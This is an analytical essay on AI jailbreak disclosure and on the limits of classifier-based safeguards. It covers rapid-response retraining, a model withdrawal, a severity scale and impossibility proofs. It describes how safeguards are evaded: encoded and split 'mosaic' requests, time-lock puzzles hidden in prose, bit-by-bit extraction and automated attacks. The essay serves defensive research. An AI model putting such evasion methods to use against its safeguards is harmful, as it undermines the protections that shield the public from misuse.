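Outside researchers often struggle to report the jailbreaks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to do so. Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons, but researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements cover all findings, and Anthropic's applies even to jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

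Other companies offer less support for reporting jailbreaks. Google relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products that have no place to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

Some secrecy is necessary, because anyone can use a method that becomes public before the developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for full prompts and harmful replies, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers at once. They also propose an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them and publish how long each developer takes to fix the problems reported. Gleave runs FAR.AI,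 which tests models for developers, so both have experience of the system they criticise, but they would also benefit from changing it.

Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes closer to their proposal. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports.

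### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. At the time, outsiders were publicly breaking some of the best new defences within hours of release. The paper therefore proposed putting less effort into perfecting fixed defences and more into noticing new attacks and adapting quickly.

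The researchers tested six types of attack, including ciphers, role-play-like scenarios and conversations that escalate gradually, on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model was guarded by an input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2. For each type of attack, they took one or more successful prompts and had a language model write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then used the originals and imitations to build five defences.

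The best defence was to retrain the classifier on the attacks, the imitations and harmless prompts. With only one real example of each attack type, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on new attacks of the same types. The reduction was 93.6% on variants the classifier had not seen, such as a different cipher, so about sixteen times as much of the original ASR remained (6.4% compared with 0.4%).

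Most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) came from the imitations. The average ASR across both test sets was 12% when the researchers retrained the classifier on repeated copies of the single example, and about 1.3% when they used 1,000 imitations per type. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the imitations lowered the ASR by about a further 40%, though it did not fall steadily with each stronger model.

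A simpler defence used a language model to write text patterns that matched the known attacks. It also cut the attack success rate on familiar types more than fifteenfold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on unseen variants. A hurried patch risks the same failure if it blocks prompts worded like the reported one but misses others that use the same technique.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. However, its training set included prompts from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless test prompts. Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so the increase may be small partly because the retrained classifier had learned the style of those prompts. False alarms could rise more among users whose prompts look different from WildChat's.

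The 93.6% figure probably also overstates performance against real attackers. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so no attacker had studied the retrained classifier and looked for its gaps. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the system adapts might design attacks around it. Nasr and colleagues later succeeded against twelve published defences, which suggests that designing attacks around the defence would make a large difference.

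Rapid response also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happens and that the first few successes do little damage. The second assumption is reasonable when a novice needs answers to dozens of questions, because the developer has time to step in before the novice gets them all. It fails if a single reply can cause serious harm.

Later results have been mixed. Anthropic's early attempts to train on machine-written attacks backfired. Patching individual jailbreaks is useful, but AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI worked to block each one.

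Developers also disagree about how quickly they can fix jailbreaks. Google has argued that this takes long-term work across several disciplines, which is one of its reasons for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The 2024 experiment supports their claim for known types of attack, but a commercial service also has to test for false alarms across far more kinds of use.

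### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a single reported jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, a commercial model Anthropic had released on Tuesday 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials that Thursday evening to share a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration that evening or the next morning.

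Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model, without explaining the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

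The government had a serious reason to worry about the safeguards, because they were all that kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the standard set by Mythos.

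Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report as isolated. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, similarly advised the company to agree when officials ask it to reassess its safeguards. He also criticized the government for relying on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive rather than a formal assessment.

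### What the Amazon report showed

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

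This is good evidence that the report contained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the vulnerabilities were easy to find. The jailbreak would have been much more serious if it had led Fable 5 to a flaw that no other model could find. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its account of the review doesn't mention testing the technique on harder code.

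Anthropic privately shared the research with Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the code contained publicly known flaws and others that the researchers had planted. She thinks the safeguards did not fail by answering the requests that worked, because these were ordinary defensive requests to repair code and test the repairs.

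The two descriptions of the results may be compatible. A script that tests a patch often has to try the attack that the patch should stop, so one person can call it a test and another an exploit. The classifier also has difficulty distinguishing tests from exploits, because the code alone may not show what its user intends.

Moussouris also argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. More than a hundred security professionals made related arguments in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. According to SC Media, the letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, also opposed the export controls but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier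 described as a threat.

The underlying dispute was over whether a developer should have to block every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that no company can currently do so, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. AISI's testing gives the first point some support, since AISI had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 but had made progress towards one in a brief first round. Ninety minutes is far too short to retrain and test a classifier, and the open letter asked for rules that allow companies "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026).

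These replies show that requiring perfect resistance before release is unworkable, but they don't settle how much risk is acceptable. A developer could reasonably keep a model available while fixing a jailbreak that offers nothing new, and withdraw it if a jailbreak provides expert help with attacks on power grids. To distinguish such cases, the two sides need an agreed way to measure severity, which they didn't have in June.

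### The new classifier and its 99%

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was right that blocking the technique would make the model less useful to defenders, but wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block it.

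The 99% applies to one technique, which Anthropic knew about and trained against. It does not measure how many other attacks succeed. Suppose attackers know ten techniques, use them equally often and succeed 20% of the time with each. If a new classifier reduces the success rate of one technique to 1% and does not affect the other nine, the overall ASR falls from 20% to 18.1%. It returns to 20% once attackers stop using the blocked technique.

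Even for this technique, the figure depends on how closely Anthropic's test prompts resembled its training prompts. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the reduction was smaller on unseen variants than on familiar attacks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts or how much they varied. Even with no failures, a test would need about 300 independent attempts to establish a block rate above 99% with 95% confidence. Anthropic acknowledges that a very small fraction of attempts may still produce some information, but says it wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker.

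The figure does show that a developer can close a specific gap within weeks. It also shows that closing a gap so near to ordinary work causes false alarms. Anthropic called the Amazon case borderline because the technique unblocked behaviour inside the safety margin, meaning behaviour that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A patch in that area adds more false alarms than one aimed at ransomware, for example, because many more people have legitimate reasons to make similar requests.

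### A scale for severity

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four axes.

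| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large gain in speed for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
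| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The evaluator adds the scores to get a provisional level, and can then use judgement to raise that level but never to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix it, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

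Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, and no other tool could have, the capability gain would have been large and the rating correspondingly severe. If someone uses a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. The evaluator stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, even if the technique is public and works the first time. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes an example at the other end of the scale, which Anthropic rates CJS-4: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

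By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be CJS-0 or close to it, because weaker models could match its results. A weakness of the scale is that the rating depends on what the evaluator used the jailbreak to do, so a powerful technique tried only on easy targets will show no capability gain. A fair rating would need tests on tasks that weaker models can't complete.

Ratings can also change without any change to the model. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but gets the full score as soon as someone posts it. This is useful for deciding what to fix first, since a public jailbreak is more urgent, but it makes two models' safeguards harder to compare because the score partly depends on whether the jailbreak stayed secret.

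Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers who score jailbreaks of their own models have a reason to understate severity, because they like to report that the models withstood outside testing. A published scale makes that harder to do, and both support Anthropic's draft. They also want independent experts to hear appeals, and they call for similar standards for other dangerous subjects. The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, although the most developed bounty programmes concern CBRN weapons.

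By November the effort had moved to a wider industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Forum had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble axes of the July draft. The article compares the system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. A shared scale would let a government compare reports about different companies' models if the companies apply it in the same way.

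### Keeping users' data

A developer needs a record of attacks on a live service to learn from them. Under agreements with some business customers, Anthropic keeps none of their conversations. This protects confidential material, but if a jailbreak succeeds in such an account and nobody reports it, Anthropic has no prompt to study. It also can't search those accounts for earlier uses of a technique it discovers later.

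Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company explained in its June statement that it wanted to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive to find, and to detect and shut down those that still succeeded. With retained conversations, it can research jailbreaks and respond to them. It can also find attackers who spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, which a classifier that scores one exchange at a time may miss.

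The privacy objection is that nearly all the people whose data the company keeps have done nothing wrong. Their conversations may include unpublished research, medical details or a company's source code. While the data exist, someone could steal them, an employee could misuse them or a court could order the company to hand them over. Some organisations may also have promised their own clients that no outside company would store their information. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

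Keeping data for only 30 days reduces these risks, but if a researcher reports a jailbreak six weeks after an attacker first used it, the earliest evidence is already gone. A longer period would help with slow attacks but expose more innocent users' data. Retention matters more for discovering jailbreaks than for training classifiers, since one recovered prompt can be enough to generate a thousand artificial variants.

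Anthropic has since tried to monitor for misuse without storing the conversations itself. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would combine zero data retention with automated monitoring. It entered public beta in November. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

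This answers much of the privacy objection, but it may make updating harder. An alert is enough for a customer to know that an account needs investigating, but retraining a classifier requires the prompt itself or a good description of the method. If the conversation never leaves the customer's storage, the developer may depend on the customer to share it. An honest company whose employee misused the model has a reason to do so, although it may hesitate to reveal confidential material, while a customer that is itself the attacker has no reason to help.

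## Why classifiers do not suffice alone

Retraining fixes the gaps that a developer knows about, but some weaknesses would remain even if the developer retrained its classifiers every day.

### Skilled attackers still get through

AISI has found working jailbreaks for every model it has tested, although some now take more time and expertise. Few people have that expertise, which protects well-guarded systems from most would-be attackers, but automation weakens this protection. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) describes an automated attack, developed by AISI, that got past classifiers Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. AISI believes it was the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

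Building such a tool may take experts, but less skilled people could run it afterwards. A bounty programme in which human red teamers find no universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

The best reply is that AISI, a government institute, found this attack before any criminal group is known to have done so. It develops new attacks so that companies can prepare for them. Automated searches also tend to leave a trail of blocked prompts, which a developer can notice by looking at an account's whole history.

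### Harmless pieces and legitimate reasons

A classifier that scores one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project that a user splits across several conversations. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. They observe that a complex text consists of parts and a structure that combines them. The parts of a harmful text are often harmless individually. Ransomware has to encrypt files, but so does backup software. If a user asks for each part in a separate conversation, the classifier never scores them together, and allowing each one is correct. A user who knows the structure can then assemble the whole.

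That last condition limits the threat. A user could in principle ask for single letters and spell out any forbidden text, but they would need to know the text already and so would learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging the risk case by case. A novice usually needs the model to explain how the parts fit together, and asking that reveals more about their intent than asking about the parts. An expert who only wants to save time can skip that question, so splitting a request helps experts more than novices.

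Monitoring across conversations is a partial defence against attackers who split a harmful request into pieces, because it can link the pieces. It fails if the attacker sends them to several companies' models, since no single developer has the whole record.

Dual-use requests are hard to classify even when they are not split into parts, because the wording doesn't show who is asking or whose permission they have. Access programmes are meant to provide that information.

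### What the impossibility proofs show

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter on replies can work perfectly, even against a single request. They reason that if a text is forbidden, a coded version should be forbidden too whenever the reader can decode it. They assume that the model can encode its answer when instructed, and that the filter has no information about which codes the reader knows.

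A consistent filter must permit everything or nothing. Suppose it forbids a certain recipe but permits the sentence "The train leaves at nine". Some reversible code turns the recipe into that sentence, and the reader might know the code, so the filter has to forbid the sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence.

The proof is valid, but its standard is stricter than anyone needs a filter to meet. It requires the filter to rule out every code a reader might know, however unlikely, whereas a real classifier estimates whether a reply is probably harmful. An attacker who lacks the recipe also cannot design a code that turns the recipe into a chosen sentence. They have to pick a general method, such as a cipher, before they see the answer, and the encoded text often looks odd.

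The proof also covers only filters that read the reply alone. Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not apply to methods that also use the prompt, and they did not consider methods that read the model's internal state. Anthropic's newer system uses both the prompt and the model's internal state.

One paper applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, to prompts. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour falls into a given category, unless that category contains all behaviours or none. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can always tell what a prompt asks for. As the paper says, the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Antivirus products face a similar difficulty in practice and are still useful.

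The worst case in the paper combines encoding a forbidden text with splitting it across conversations. Even if a filter permits only two replies, a user can treat one as 0 and the other as 1 and extract the text one bit per conversation. A 500-word answer has roughly 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits each. An attacker would need 24,000 conversations and a model that made no mistakes, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing. A filter therefore can't guarantee that a forbidden text stays blocked, but it can greatly increase the work needed to extract it.

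#### A puzzle that the filter has no time to solve

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their argument on the gap in computing power between a model and its filter. Their main theorem has four premises:

1. The model gives harmful output in response to some prompts.
2. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights while in use.
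3. The filter has to accept nearly all ordinary prompts, which vary widely.
4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that take little time to make but a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel.

The best-known puzzle of this kind uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two large secret primes to get n, picks a number r, and locks a message with a key derived from

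r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n. Anyone who knows only n has to start from r and square t times, one squaring after another. The maker can use the two primes to shrink the exponent first. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs only about three thousand multiplications.

The finished puzzle looks like a string of random digits, which a filter could learn to block, so Ball and colleagues hide it in ordinary prose. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely next words, and they replace those numbers with the puzzle. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one, but a model with more time can recover the numbers from the words, solve the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction.

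This proves that such a model could exist, but not that Claude or GPT is one. The model in the proof has a special routine for finding and solving puzzles, and the paper acknowledges that the model's behaviour may be contrived. A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), answers that a filter built without access to a model's internals ought to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but a company that guards only its own model doesn't need one. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by applying it to any filter-based system and any future technology.

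The premise about speed is realistic, since developers want classifiers that use a small fraction of the model's compute. The premise about access is less realistic, because a probe reads the guarded model's activations, which may reveal a hidden request if the model has decoded it. A classifier that reads the reply doesn't have to decode the request either, provided the model answers in plain language.

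Ball and colleagues have another theorem about filtering replies, which holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. It assumes a kind of harm that no filter can recognise in the text. As an example of harm that is hard to judge, they give a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Explicit instructions for making a weapon are much closer to this easy case, but some dual-use research is harder to judge.

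The 2026 version adds a small experiment with two open guard models and 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through about 34% of the prompts in their original form, and 66% to 88% when the researchers encoded them in various simple ways. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the original prompts, and encoding made less difference. The results support the idea that a small filter misses what it cannot decode, but they are not attack success rates, because a prompt that gets past the filter does not necessarily produce a harmful answer.

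Commercial systems have had the same problem. Quanta Magazine reports that another team got encoded requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and that the models decoded and answered them. Anthropic's first input classifier didn't need to decode such messages because it blocked any attempt to set up a code.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, separate classifiers stopped far more attacks than refusal training did, although refusal training puts judgement inside the model. Practical results so far do not favour Ball and colleagues' conclusion that judgement has to be part of the model and cannot come from a filter outside it.

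### Jailbreaks that leave the answer intact

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it also makes the model's answers worse, as elaborate disguises once did. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on Claude Opus 4. One cut its score on a four-option multiple-choice science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the other cut it to 49%.

Stronger models lose much less capability than weaker ones when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers, and 19 used codes. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, and compared the scores with the models' scores without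 a jailbreak. They asked every question in ten ways and kept the results of whichever way worked best for each jailbreak and benchmark.

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6 lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it could reason at maximum length.

On the same relative scale, Opus 4 had lost 56% and 34% in the earlier test. Part of the difference comes from the choice of attacks and questions. The earlier figures cover only two attacks and one test, which demands the most reasoning of the five in the newer study. Jailbreaks lowered scores on that test by an average of 21.8% across all the models, compared with 12.0% on the test that depended most on recall. The decline from Haiku to Opus within the newer study is better evidence because every model faced the same jailbreaks.

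Much of the improvement seems to come from decoding. Opus 4.5 could read codes that defeated Haiku 4.5, and models that decoded questions more reliably also answered them more accurately. This makes one of Glukhov and colleagues' assumptions more realistic than it was in 2023, when models often made mistakes when told to transform text.

Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got through. Some complicated codes got through on 52% to 92% of the prompts but lowered the model's score by about a third. The automated attack that Davies and colleagues had reported got through on 92% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%.

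The study may understate how much jailbreaks reduce a model's performance in real misuse, because an attacker has no answer key and can't know which of ten ways of asking worked best. Performance may also drop more on long tasks than on single questions. In a preliminary test, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on an agentic task. The researchers had to assume, though, that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones, and they tested only Claude models.

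They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse when arguing that the model is safe, unless the developers have tested that particular model, jailbreak and task. This advice seems right even if the 7.7% figure is too low, because the most worrying attack in the study did almost no damage to the answers.

### Layers that fail on the same attacks

How much a second filter helps depends on whether it catches attacks that the first one misses. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% still get past both, and the second filter adds only computation and false alarms.

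Most real pairs fall somewhere between. For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent filters.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They used 100 harmful requests and two automated attacks that could adapt to each safeguard. One attack searched by recombining stock sentences, and the other used a language model that rewrote its own prompts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

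| Safeguard | Sentence search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model that classifies prompts and replies | 3% | 19% |
| Standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Vote over several altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Two probes and two filters on the prompt's wording | 72% to 75% | 21% to 24% |

Against the sentence search, the guard model did nearly all the work, and five of the other six safeguards changed little. Someone who saw only those results might keep the guard and remove the rest. Against the rewriting attack, however, the guard barely helped, while the standing instruction, which had been useless before, cut the success rate by about two-thirds. (The rewriting attack had about a thirtieth as many tries, so the two columns don't show which attack is stronger.)

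The probes also did badly. One blocked 89 of the 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts that the sentence search produced against it. Anthropic found that its probe and text classifier make different errors, which is encouraging, but it measured this on stored attacks.

Combining the safeguards helped less than expected from their separate results. Based on those results, the sentence search should have got past the six safeguards other than the guard model on 47% of attempts, but it succeeded on 57% against the six combined. With the guard model added, the search succeeded on 2.3% of attempts, which was not distinguishable in the study from the 3% against the guard model alone.

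The extra layers also led to more refusals of harmless requests. On 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8%. It refused 26% with the guard model and 83% with all seven safeguards. It answered 23 of the requests when each safeguard was used alone but refused them when all seven were used together.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also examined why the safeguards failed on the same requests. The overlap between any two safeguards' failures was not noticeably greater than the overlap between the successes of two attack runs on the unprotected model. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the association among the safeguards other than the guard. Much of the overlap therefore came from the model and the requests, and the study gives no clear evidence that particular safeguards shared a weakness.

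Vicuna-7B is an old model with weak refusals, and the attacks used single messages, so none of these percentages applies to Claude or GPT. On a second model that refused more readily, attacks succeeded too rarely for some of the comparisons to be informative. Even so, a developer cannot measure a whole system's safety by multiplying the miss rates of its separate layers, and has to test the assembled system with more than one kind of attack. This lesson applies to other models because it follows from the formula as well as the experiment.

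### Models that nobody guards

A classifier protects a model only while the developer controls the computers it runs on, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the classifier. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but users can undo it with further training. Ball and colleagues experimented on altered versions of three open models that answered harmful questions when no filter was in place.

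A developer can instead try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Quanta Magazine calls this approach challenging, because modern models learn from nearly the whole internet. A user can't simply switch this protection off, but someone who has the missing documents could put them in a prompt or train the model on them.

An attacker can also choose a hosted model with weaker safeguards, which limits what a strong classifier achieves. FAR.AI's comparison found large differences in safeguards between developers. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, whose weights anyone can download, matched Fable 5's results from the Amazon report. Blocking the report's requests on Fable 5 therefore inconveniences defenders but hardly slows an attacker who knows about Kimi.

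Guarding a model with a classifier is much easier to justify when the model can do something that no unguarded model can. The classifier then keeps most attackers from using that ability until an open model also has it. The delay helps if defenders use it to prepare, for example by finding and patching the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit.

### What the other layers cover

Developers present classifiers as one part of a larger system. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards combine several mechanisms, none of which is a perfect defence alone. These mechanisms include training the model to decline dangerous requests and analysing patterns of misuse afterwards.

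Refusal training covers subjects that the classifiers do not screen, such as counterfeiting money. The model also has to understand a disguised request before it can answer, so it can refuse requests that a smaller classifier could not decode, though Anthropic's earlier tests showed that it often does not. Refusal training is no better than a classifier at telling a professional from an impostor.

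Access controls decide who may use a capability before anyone sends a prompt, and they can also limit what the model itself may do. Glukhov and colleagues propose sorting users and sources of text into trusted and untrusted, and keeping untrusted text away from sensitive tools and data. For example, a model that has just read an unknown web page might lose permission to send email. This restriction works even when nobody can tell whether the page contains hidden instructions. A developer could go further and allow only prompts and replies from an approved list. That would come close to guaranteeing safety, but it would reduce the model to a large lookup table.

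Reviewing logs later has two advantages over screening in real time. The reviewer can look at many conversations together, which helps detect harmful requests split into harmless parts. The developer can also use far more computation on a suspicious conversation, because no user is waiting for a reply. The theorem about time-lock puzzles depends on the filter being weaker than the model, and a slow review need not be weaker. The drawback is that the user already has the answer by the time the logs are reviewed, so log review is a better defence against a harmful project that takes weeks than against a single damaging reply.

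When a review finds misuse, banning the account makes it harder for the attacker to continue. Bans work best against attackers who need hundreds of failed attempts to find a jailbreak, and much less well against those who already have a working one. Attackers can also open new accounts or steal them, so weak checks on who may sign up make bans less effective.

Safeguards outside the model apply no matter which model an attacker used, including a downloaded one. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, chemical suppliers can check their customers, and software companies can patch vulnerabilities. Even a person with complete instructions still has to get past these safeguards. But they do little against harms that need no special materials, such as an attack on software that its owner never updates.

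### The value of cost and delay

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It wants to make successful jailbreaks require substantial resources, and to ensure that it or its partners find the serious ones before criminals do.

AISI's experience suggests that jailbreaking can become much harder. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AISI researcher says that some safeguards have improved considerably, though all remain vulnerable. The researcher adds that outsiders find this progress hard to follow because social media posts make jailbreaking look very easy, while some company papers make it look hard.

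Slowing attackers down is especially valuable in combination with monitoring. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each day of noticing and stopping someone who is searching for a jailbreak. A one-day search goes unnoticed 90% of the time, but a thirty-day search goes unnoticed only about 4% of the time. A classifier that only delays attackers can therefore prevent most of their attacks if the developer is also monitoring for them.

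The argument is weaker for attackers who can spread a search over many accounts, and it fails for those who obtain a finished jailbreak from someone else. It also depends on the harm, because even a 4% chance of escaping notice may be too high for an attack that could kill a great many people, especially if many people try.
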